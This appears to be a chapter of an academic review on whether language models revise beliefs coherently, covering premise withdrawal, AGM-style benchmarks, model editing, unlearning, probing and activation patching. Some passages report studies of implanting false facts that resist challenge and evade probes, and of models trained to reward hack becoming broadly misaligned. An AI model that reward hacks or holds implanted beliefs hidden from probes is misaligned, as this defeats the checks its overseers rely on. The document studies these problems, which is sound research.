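The explanations are easier to tell apart when the experimenter changes the input text and not the weights, because the experimenter then knows the premises and what follows from them. When the experimenter changes the weights, nobody has a list of what the model believed beforehand, and the procedure may change much more or much less than the intended belief.

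### Withdrawing a reason in the text

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi asked ten open-weight models a question and, after they answered, withdrew one of the premises. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. If the user withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In other cases another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

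To find the correct answer, one deletes the withdrawn sentence and works out what follows from the rest, as with a belief base. (This isn't quite contraction, because the remaining sentences might still imply the deleted one.)

The models always answered the simple task correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing collections of problems. bAbI involves tracking changes in a short story, while FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical inference. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, both when the model answers directly and when it writes brief reasoning first.

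| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stand, direct | Should stand, reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Written reasoning helped in every task when the answer should have stayed the same, but even with it the models dropped a correct choice of candidate about a quarter of the time. Results on the two logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models made many mistakes on them before anyone withdrew anything. On bAbI, the direct answers were worse when the answer should have changed, so the models don't always abandon too much.

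The mistake in the candidates task resembles the one that Doyle's truth maintenance system makes when it has recorded only one of two reasons for a conclusion. But the language models still had the other reason, because B's score was in the input. They therefore either misunderstood the withdrawal or responded to it wrongly. Some of the written reasoning suggests a misunderstanding. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, some models seem to have excluded that candidate as ineligible, which is a different change and calls for a different answer.

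Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence did little to correct this. In cases where the answer should stand, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on examples of the candidates task raised accuracy in these cases to at least 98.8 per cent on that task for all five models, including one that had started at 17.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on each of the other tasks also produced large gains on the task used for training. But training on candidates alone raised accuracy in these cases by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter.

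Fine-tuning changed what the models did with the same premises, so it changed something like a policy for using them. What the models learned transferred weakly, which suggests that much of it was specific to the task. Park and colleagues leave open whether any of it is a general ability to reassess evidence.

### Testing models against the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests revision more broadly, using 2,400 artificial scenarios and seven models. It draws on six requirements from AGM theory:

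- **Success.** The believer accepts the new sentence.
- **Consistency.** The resulting beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- **Inclusion.** The believer ends up with nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and what follows from them together.
- **Vacuity.** If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the believer gives nothing up.
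- **Extensionality.** Logically equivalent news has the same effect.
- **Preservation.** Beliefs unrelated to the news survive.

The models usually satisfied success and consistency but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. The benchmark also applies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates to sequences of changes, where the models often kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but got worse faster as changes accumulated.

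We couldn't infer a model's base from a perfect score, since Abe and Bob both satisfy the basic AGM postulates. Preservation is especially awkward to score because someone has to decide which beliefs are unrelated. For Abe, Ms Smith's vote is unrelated to the party's decision, but for Bob the two are related.

A model with an orderly base can still fail a test based on the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Suppose Cora's only basic belief is p∧q, where p is that the party supports the subsidy and q is a claim about Ms Smith. When she learns that the party opposes the subsidy, she gives up p∧q, and her base becomes {¬p}. If she then learns that the party supports it after all, her base becomes {p}, and she has no view about Ms Smith. The postulates require her to end up with the beliefs she would have if she had heard only the second piece of news, and those include q. A model that revised Cora's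 base exactly as the theory of bases prescribes would therefore fail the test for giving up too much.

### What an edit is supposed to change

Model editing applies the same test to a model's weights. An editing method usually takes a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, and changes the object. For example, it might adjust the weights of a model that gives *Renaissance* as Beyoncé's latest album until the model gives *Cowboy Carter* instead. The model should then also give a higher number when asked how many studio albums she has released, but its answer about her birthplace should stay the same.

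*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems with model editing. Several concern what the right result of an edit would be. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else? A base containing "Obama is American" and "Trudeau is Canadian" does not settle this, because the believer also needs a policy for choosing which beliefs to give up. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs, which editors rarely check.

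A typical edit also comes without a source or any other context. A person who read that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so. An editing method receives only the beginning of the sentence and the word that should complete it, and has to make the model treat the completed sentence as true.

It is also unclear whether a model has beliefs that anyone could edit. Models learn from text by many authors who disagree, so a model may imitate different authors in different contexts instead of having one view. An edit without context does not specify whose view it should change. Most training also uses a fixed body of text, which gives a model little practice in revising what it has learned. Hase and colleagues see no reason why a few more steps of training to predict the next word should amount to rational revision.

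When an edit fails to spread, they offer three possible explanations: the editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training text. These don't include the possibility that Abe illustrates, that the other answer stays the same because the model holds it independently.

### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues avoided arguments about the right result by building an artificial world in which they could calculate it. They took people, places and other items from Wikidata, a public database, and generated simple sentences about them. Some properties depended on others. For example, where someone had studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on this text until it had memorised more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 true facts.

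They then compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. To estimate where someone studied, this reasoner gives each possible place a starting count of one, adds one for every sentence that names it, and divides each count by the total. It treats an edit as a large number of extra sentences.

To estimate how likely the person is to have a given occupation, the reasoner takes the share of each possible university's former students who have that occupation, multiplies it by the probability that the person studied there, and adds the results. Suppose the person could have attended only two universities, and 70 per cent of the first's former students are politicians but none of the second's are. If an edit makes the reasoner 95 per cent sure that the person attended the first, it should be about 67 per cent sure (0.95 × 0.7) that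 the person is a politician.

After the edits, the language model's answers matched the reasoner's 100 per cent of the time on the sentences the edits targeted. When an edit should also have changed a dependent fact, such as an occupation, the model's answers about that fact matched the reasoner's 97 per cent of the time before the edit and 1 per cent of the time after it.

This may not be a complete failure of revision, because the comparison favours Bob. The training text stated each person's occupation as well as where they studied. The ideal reasoner used the occupation sentences only to learn general patterns, and inferred each individual's occupation from their place of study. A language model that had memorised someone's occupation separately would have a reason to keep it, as Abe does with his belief about Ms Smith.

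Another result does suggest that the intervention was clumsy. In one example, Hase and colleagues taught the model that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. But when they gave it that sentence followed by "is", the model did not come to expect "true" as the next word. Separate storage of an occupation can't explain this. The model's small size may explain it, since even before the edit the model did not seem to have learned what "true", "not", "and" and "or" meant.

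### Do edits reach implied facts?

The study of such side effects in ordinary language models owes much to RippleEdits, which *ChainEdit* (2025) describes as the first benchmark to test for both wanted and unwanted effects of an edit. Roi Cohen and colleagues developed it, and later researchers still use its questions. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains them using an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then:

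- give the new sibling's profession when someone asks for the profession of Prince's sibling;
- name the new sibling when someone asks about the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- name the new sibling when someone uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson;
- give the same answer as before about Prince's mother.

Other questions test logical generalisation, which covers facts that follow from the meaning of the relation. For example, if someone is Prince's sibling, then Prince is that person's sibling. *SUIT* (2025) introduced an editing method of the same name and compared it with two others, AlphaEdit and MEMIT, on 100 edits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

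| Question type | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 21 | 19 | 26 |
| Facts about the new sibling | 48 | 26 | 50 |
| Descriptions of Prince | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other names for Prince | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Other facts about Prince | 60 | 22 | 50 |

Edits made with AlphaEdit and SUIT always carried over to another name for the same person, but never to a description, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for Prince. Models probably don't store the siblings of record-label founders as separate facts, so this doesn't look like Abe's independent belief. The edit may have changed how the model processes Prince's name without changing how it gets from the label to its founder's family.

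Even when a model answers correctly after an edit, it may not have inferred anything. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9 per cent of the questions about wanted and unwanted effects have answers that appear word for word in the edit, so a model can copy them.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on the model GPT-J. On average, edits changed 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but they also disturbed 64.7 per cent of the facts that the model had previously got right and should have kept. If an edit changes dependent and independent facts at about the same rate, the changes are very weak evidence of which facts depended on which.

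Their own method did better on both counts, but it edits the implied facts along with the original one. They gave the same help to the methods they compared it with. This may be a sensible way to update a model, but it no longer tests dependence, because Abe would also change his mind about Ms Smith if someone told him about her vote at the same time as the party's.

Other work confirms that an edit can work for one way of asking and fail for another. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights learned facts written in a plain question-and-answer format. It then answered 78 per cent of reworded questions correctly in that format, but only 30 per cent in a chat format. When the fact was included in the input text instead, it got 80 per cent right. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models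 trained to reason at length often return to the outdated fact while thinking, even when the edit has made the right next word likely. In such cases the edit has changed an answer without contracting the old belief.

### When an edit changes the policy

Editing can also affect how a model responds to later evidence about unedited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) gave a model passages that contradicted its answers from memory. He compared the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the passage's answer, before and after 1,000 edits to other facts.

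In the cleanest case, the edits left the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unchanged to four decimal places. But the model's reliance on its memory versus the passage varied 36 per cent less across unedited facts, so it distinguished less between cases where it should trust its memory and those where it should trust the passage. The error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent in the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident.

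A model's change policy includes how readily it gives up a remembered answer. These edits were meant to replace particular beliefs, but they changed that policy for other beliefs. A test that edits one fact and then adds contrary evidence about another may therefore be measuring a policy that the edit created.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

One could object that these methods are too crude, and that a model would draw the right consequences if it really believed the new fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They implanted the facts in a model with 70 billion weights by writing persuasive instructions in the input, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, or fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the fact was true, mixed with an equal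 number of ordinary web pages.

They then tested for effects well beyond the fact itself by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. The instructions and the documents usually changed these answers, but AlphaEdit did so unreliably.

Instructions and documents had different effects when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue with them over four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

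*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to narrow this gap by training a model to treat facts in its input as though it had learned them from documents. The model believed them more than it would have from instructions alone, but it still gave them up under repeated challenges more readily than models trained on documents did.

Even the model trained on documents wasn't always consistent. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Standard probes usually classified the implanted facts as true. Probes trained to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them, but missed the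 most plausible ones learned from documents.

These results show that a model can use an implanted fact widely and defend it, but not that its other new answers depend on that fact. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including possible implications. A model may therefore have learned directly from the documents that bakeries replace their ovens often, and would then hold that belief independently of the claim about baking temperature. Estimates several steps removed from anything in the documents are better evidence of inference. A clearer test would be to withdraw the claim about baking temperature and see whether the model also drops its beliefs about maintenance and safety. The debates challenged the implanted facts, but Slocum and colleagues scored only whether the model still accepted those facts.

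In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied how an implanted view affects later learning. They trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and its answers about reward hacking became favourable. They then trained the model on tasks where it learned to reward hack. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and they hoped this would not happen if the model believed reward hacking was acceptable.

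The documents about reward hacking did not stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned, but telling it during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable did. In the same experiments, documents steered later learning predictably when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. A model can therefore express one view and still learn as though it held another. One explanation is that the documents added a new belief about reward hacking without removing the old association, which later training drew on.

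### Removing a fact and whatever implies it

Unlearning raises the problem of dependence in reverse, because a model that no longer answers a question directly can still work out the answer if it knows facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls unlearning deep when a method removes enough to prevent this. The paper writes Ω(K, R) for everything that a set of rules R can derive from a set of facts K. Ω works like Cn but uses only the rules in R. A method that removes the facts in U has deeply unlearned a fact k when k is not in Ω(K \ U, R), where K \ U is what remains of K.

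Suppose a model has learned three facts about an invented family:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (k).
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross (a).
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross (b).

Under one of the rules, a husband's child is also the wife's child, so a and b together imply k. To remove k, the method also has to remove a or b.

This is the same problem as cutting kernels in a belief base. The kernels for k are {k} and {a, b}, and a successful cut removes at least one fact from each. Wu and colleagues' procedure finds the combinations of facts that imply the target and picks a random fact to remove from each one it hasn't already broken. It then does the same for every fact it picks, since other facts might imply that one too. Finally, it restores any fact it didn't need to remove. The facts the model should keep then form a single remainder, as in maxichoice contraction,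 but with family rules in place of classical logic.

As with contraction, there may be several acceptable results. Here the model could keep either a or b. For more than half of the facts in Wu and colleagues' artificial data, the procedure found between 6 and 17 minimal sets to remove. They did not specify which set a method should remove, and scored each unlearning method against the minimal set it came closest to removing.

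Researchers trained four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people. They then applied four unlearning methods to 55 of the relationships, one at a time. No method removed at least 80 per cent of a minimal set of facts whose removal would stop the target from being deduced while keeping at least 80 per cent of the other facts. The best result at that level of removal kept 77 per cent of the other facts. Unlearning damaged family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs, so some of the damage seems to have come from similarity of subject rather than logical support.

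Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried the idea on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about Harry Potter characters. If a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it can still infer this from the fact that they have the same parents. Wang and colleagues searched for such supporting facts by questioning the model and by reading names from its internal activity, and used another model to check whether the facts supported the target. They then looked for sets of facts whose removal would break every chain of support they had found, and chose the set in which the model had the lowest total confidence.

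This penalty works as a change policy. Like epistemic entrenchment, it tends to protect firmly held beliefs. But the penalties are added together, so the policy may give up one firmly held fact to save several weaker ones. The researchers supplied this policy rather than finding it in the model.

The next table shows the results for one of the five unlearning methods tested. The support score measures how far unlearning weakened the chains that imply the targets, with 0 meaning no change on average and 1 meaning every chain was broken. "Nearby" is the percentage of related facts outside those chains for which the model's answer stayed the same.

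| Facts removed | Qwen support | Qwen nearby | Gemma support | Gemma nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8 | 0.387 | 92.6 |
| Targets and all support found | 0.947 | 61.3 | 0.999 | 19.6 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.883 | 89.1 | 0.583 | 84.4 |

Removing all the support did the most damage to nearby facts, and the cut avoided much of that damage. On Gemma, however, the cut left many of the chains fairly strong. The search may also have missed some chains. A model that no longer states a fact may still hold traces of it, as the models that quickly relearned Korean did.

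A successful cut also doesn't show that the target was a derived belief. Wang and colleagues selected targets that the model could already recognise directly, and looked for facts from which someone could infer them. A model might have learned that Ron and Ginny are siblings from a sentence stating it, without ever using the facts about their parents.

In the first row of the table, removing only the targets also weakened much of their support. This is odd if unlearning deletes sentences from a base, because deleting k should leave a and b untouched. Some of the targets may have supported one another, but the training procedure also matters. When Wang and colleagues repeated the removal on Qwen using LoRA rather than training all the weights, the score was −0.377 instead of 0.555, so the model was on average more confident in the supporting facts than before. Both runs began with the same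 model and aimed to remove the same targets, so the opposite results must come from the intervention rather than from a difference in the original base or change policy.

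## Can the stored structure be read without changing the network?

Fine-tuning, editing and unlearning all change a network's weights, and often change more than the belief they target. Researchers can instead examine the network's internal activity while it answers questions, without changing the weights. If a network gives the answers that Abe and Bob share, researchers would want to know whether its answer about Ms Smith depends on its information about the party.

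### What a probe can find

To train a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false and run each through the network. They record the activity in one layer, usually at the last word, and adjust the probe until it labels most of the statements correctly from that activity alone. Then they test it on new statements. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether someone who is considering a claim believes it.

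A scan of Abe and Bob would correctly show that both believe p, q and p↔q, but not that Abe holds q in its own right while Bob derives it. A probe likewise detects members of the belief set, but its output doesn't show which of them belong to the base.

A probe can even find a sentence that the network does not represent separately. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) encoded two values, each 1 or −1, in a list of 64 numbers and trained probes to tell whether the values were equal. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, equality is the biconditional p↔q. A linear probe did no better than guessing. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of numbers, was always right, but only because it computed the biconditional itself.

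Linear probes are more informative because they can't multiply two values together. Suppose true is coded as 1 and false as −1, so that q is the product of p and p↔q. If a layer contains p and p↔q but not q, a linear probe would find the first two and miss q. If the layer contains p and q instead, the probe would miss p↔q. This difference might give a clue to how a network reaches its answer. But any network that answers the question about Ms Smith has to make q readable no later than its final layer, and a network may also contain readable information that it doesn't use.

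### Criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something a probe has found is a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It gives consistent results for a statement, its negation, its rewordings and its combinations with other statements.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
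- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way that believers rely on beliefs, to decide what to output.

High accuracy doesn't establish that a probe tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test statements. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence isn't enough either, since a probe could instead track what most Westerners believe, which may be about as coherent as the truth. To test whether the model uses the representation, researchers can change it from "true" to "false" during a run and see whether the model's answers get worse.

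Networks like Abe and Bob could both meet all four criteria for p, q and p↔q. The coherence criterion favours the belief set, because it requires a representation that extends to logical combinations of statements. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict their criteria to what a model believes at one time. They leave open whether its beliefs must also change in a reasonable way, partly because methods for comparing beliefs over time were still undeveloped. Since two statically equivalent bases differ only in how they change, the criteria can help identify a belief but cannot show whether the model holds it independently of its other beliefs.

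### Matched outputs and the final layer

Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, probing the final layer can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input.

A language model's last step multiplies its final hidden state h, a list of d numbers, by a table Λ that has one row for each possible next word. The result is a score for every word. Suppose a second network has the hidden state h∗ and the table Λ∗, and the scores match for every input x:

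Λ∗h∗(x) = Λh(x)

Then there is an invertible table M such that h∗(x) = Mh(x) for every input. If the last step also adds a fixed number to each score, the relation becomes an affine map, h∗(x) = Mh(x) + b, where b is a fixed list of numbers. Because M is invertible, one can recover either network's hidden state from the other's.

The proof assumes that both hidden states contain d numbers, that the first network's states vary in all d directions, and that both tables have rank d. Rank d means that any change in the hidden state changes some score, so the hidden state can be calculated from the scores, which are the same for both networks.

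Every linear or quadratic probe of one network's final layer therefore has an exact counterpart of the same kind for the other, which gives the same result for every input. So if such a probe finds q in the final layer of the network like Abe, an equally simple one will find it in that of the network like Bob. A similarity score such as Mutlu's may still differ between the two layers, unless affine maps leave the score unchanged.

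In the toy networks with weights u, v and w, we can treat the single output number as the final hidden state. It is 1 for both questions in both networks, so their final layers are identical. Yet only the network like Bob changes its answer about Ms Smith after training on the party, because the networks differ in the weights that produce the final state. Lee and Kondor's theorem does not cover those weights, and they note that earlier layers need not be related by an affine map.

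The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier example of two networks that add their inputs, because they have two hidden units but only one output. The two questions activated separate hidden units in one network and the same unit in the other. No invertible map connects these patterns, because it would have to turn one state into two. The networks that Braun and colleagues studied can also have directions of hidden activity that never affect the output. This freedom mostly disappears when the weights are as small as possible, because all solutions with the smallest weights have the same hidden activity for the training data, apart from rotations and reflections.

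In a language model the rank condition is easier to meet, because the vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state. But real models' output distributions rarely match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their final hidden states are far from linearly related. This is possible because KL divergence gives very little weight to improbable words, and the models' scores for those words can differ greatly. The low KL divergence in the Korean experiment therefore does not establish that even the models' final layers were alike. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure do have similar hidden states. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate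 version of their own theorem, in which the error depends on how strongly each direction of the hidden state affects the scores.

Successfully transferring a probe between two models is also weak evidence that they store information in the same way. Lee and Kondor transferred probes for properties such as toxicity and sentiment from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labelled examples from the Mistral model. The transferred probes scored from 0.67 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the models came from different companies and had not been matched.

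### Looking up an answer or working it out

Activation patching means replacing part of a network's internal activity during a run to see whether the output changes. The weights stay the same, so the network is unchanged afterwards. Unlike a probe, patching can test whether the network uses a piece of information to reach an answer.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used it to study questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. A network can store the answer, 1964, as a separate fact, or work it out by recalling first that Barack's wife is Michelle and then when Michelle was born. Michelle is the "bridge" between the two facts.

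The researchers first run the network on the original question and record its activity. Next, they run it on the same question with one word changed, for instance "mother" instead of "wife". Finally, they run the original question again, but replace one layer's activity at that word with its activity from the second run. If the answer changes, then the answer depends on what that layer contains at that word.

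Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 basic facts, along with many of the facts that follow from combining two basic facts. In one run, the network answered over 99 per cent of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 steps, but at most 9.2 per cent of questions about new combinations of the same basic facts. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of those too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

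At first, using patching to replace the bridge had little effect on the answers to training questions, so the network had probably memorised most of them. Later the effect was much larger, suggesting that the lower layers found the bridge and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. The answers to the training questions were the same throughout, but the network seemed to have moved from storing the combined facts to deriving them. On those questions, the early and late networks resemble Abe and Bob, although one could tell the networks apart without patching by testing them on the new combinations.

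Wang and colleagues explain the change by the number of facts the network has to store. In the run they analysed, the training data contained roughly 342,000 combined facts, about nine for every basic fact used to make them. A network that memorised everything would need to store about 382,000 facts. A network that derived the combined facts would need to store at most 80,000, because it might need two copies of each basic fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training that favours small weights tends to produce the arrangement that stores fewer facts.

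The second copy complicates any comparison with a belief base. If a network uses one copy of a party's position to answer direct questions and another to work out how the party's members vote, changing the first may not affect its answers about the votes. The network would then look like Abe, even though it derives the votes from the party's position.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) devised a stricter form of patching. They copy the activity that should represent Michelle when the network processes a question about Barack's wife, then insert it into an unrelated question, such as who employs Anna's brother. The test succeeds only if the network names Michelle's employer. Damage to the network's processing might change the answer, but would be unlikely to produce that one.

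Their results also show that a probe can find information the network does not use to work out its answers. Early in training, when the network had only memorised its answers, they could already read the bridge from its activity in 92.1 per cent of cases, but the patching test almost never succeeded.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a similar difference affected later learning. They trained transformers that reuse the same weights in successive layers, and varied which combined facts the training included. One network combined the original facts about as well as the others, but the correct bridge did not appear in its middle layers. The researchers then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. The network without the bridge memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. Networks with the bridge often could when the new fact came first, but they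 struggled when it came second, even when they had found the right bridge.

This comes close to showing that internal differences predict how networks with similar behaviour will learn. But He and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy rather than checking whether they gave the same answer to every question. The networks had also been trained on different combinations, which could have affected later learning in other ways.

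Researchers can apply the same approach to beliefs described in the input. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares two kinds of story. In one, the text states that Anna believes a cup is blue. In the other, the text says that she saw someone paint the cup blue but missed a later coat of red, and the model has to work out her belief. Steele and colleagues found the part of the model's activity that controlled the answer in each case. The two parts overlapped, and in models without instruction training, either one controlled the other kind of answer at 74 to 97 per cent of its usual strength.

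Once the model had filled in Anna's belief, the result looked much the same whether the text had stated the belief or the model had derived it. Changing the premises distinguished the two cases. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the character saw, the derived belief changed in about 99 per cent of cases. When they instead added a sentence about what she saw to a text that stated her belief, the belief stayed the same in at least 95 per cent of cases. These are beliefs that the model attributes to a character, so the results don't show how it stores its own. But they do show that researchers may need to trace an answer back to its premises, because the answer itself contains little information about them.

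In ordinary language models, patching results can be harder to interpret. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units that seemed important for naming capital cities. Setting their activity to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activity with their activity from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The model needed some signal from these units, but there was no evidence that the signal was about any particular country.

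Yavuz then tried questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activity of 12 units from a question about the country often made the model answer with the bridge, "France", instead of "Paris". Across three models, the answer began with the bridge in 26 of 32 cases, and patching random units never changed the preferred answer. The chosen units therefore matter, but the patch may have just made the model answer the question about the country. Activity from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption. Ye and colleagues' test is better evidence of derivation because it requires the model to use the inserted bridge in a new calculation.

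### When several explanations fit

Even a successful patching experiment may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that could reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's internal activity fitted about 536 different arrangements of logical steps.

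They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible procedures and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. The number of explanations grew rapidly in larger networks. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the tasks had to share the same units, but did not eliminate the problem of multiple explanations.

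*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the point to language models by proving that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. In Yavuz's results, for example, patching all 12 units changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, patching either of two groups with no units in common would have been enough.

Some of this variety may reflect real redundancy. A believer with the base {p, q, p↔q} has two independent grounds for q, and removing either leaves the other. A researcher who found a direct route and a route through the party would be right to report both. In other cases, the analysis may create the variety. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to look for circuits, and the circuits it found were not functionally interchangeable, so they could not all be different descriptions of the same mechanism.

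Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets researchers predict or control a network. That standard is sensible here because Abe's and Bob's bases lead to different predictions. But accurate predictions don't prove that an explanation identifies the cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), certain internal patterns predicted how models would handle new kinds of sentences, even though causal tests suggested that the patterns worked against that behaviour.

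### Logging beliefs and their reasons

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, "thought logging", which would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. He also proposes "reason logging", which would add a link from one attitude to another whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second, and "mechanism logging", which would record the internal processes responsible.

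An ordinary thought log would be the same for Abe and Bob, but a reason log would differ:

| Belief | Reason in Abe's log | Reason in Bob's log |
|---|---|---|
| The party will support the proposal (p) | none | none |
| Ms Smith will vote for it (q) | none | p and p↔q |
| She will do as the party does (p↔q) | p and q | none |

Deleting every belief that has a reason would leave exactly the two men's bases. This won't always work, because someone can hold q in its own right and also have an argument for it. A log of how beliefs formed can also go out of date, as Doyle's records could. If Bob later hears Ms Smith announce her vote, he no longer needs his original reason. The log would have to record what supports a belief now and whether the person would still hold it without that support.

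Chalmers also points out that a complete log might be infinite, as a belief set is. He suggests recording only active judgements, recording the most important attitudes, or letting users search for the ones they want. Another option is to record only the belief base, meaning the beliefs the system holds in their own right, but this requires knowing which beliefs those are.

No existing method produces such a log. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to look for where a model processes a fact, handles one chosen fact at a time. With most probes, researchers must also decide in advance what to look for. Chalmers describes a more flexible method that uses separate probes for names, countries and the links between them, and so can read combinations such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method still recovers only what the model represents, not the reasons behind those representations.

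### A test of two matched networks

He and colleagues' experiment suggests a more direct test for a difference in storage. The test is easiest in an artificial world small enough for researchers to ask every question about it. Suppose this world has 50 political parties with 20 members each. Every party has 12 recorded properties, including its position on steel, its leader and its home city. Members share their party's position, follow its leader and work in its home city, and so on for the other properties.

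This gives 1,000 facts about who belongs to which party, 600 facts about the parties and 12,000 facts about members that follow from these. There are 7.5 derived facts for every basic one, a ratio similar to those at which Wang and colleagues' networks learned to derive answers.

The researchers would train many networks on all 13,600 facts, stopping some early and training others for much longer. The networks should reuse weights across layers, as He and colleagues' did, to reduce the problem of second copies. They would then look for pairs of networks that give the same answer to every question and assign similar log-probabilities to both right and wrong answers. They could match a pair more quickly by training one network to imitate the other, but this might change how the imitating network stores the facts.

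Before changing any weights, the researchers would use patching to predict which answers depend on a member's party. To test Ms Smith's position on steel, they would ask the network about a member of another party, copy the activity that represents that party, and insert it when the network is asked about Ms Smith. If the network then gives the other party's position, they would predict that its answer will change when Ms Smith changes party. They would make and record 12 such predictions about her for each network.

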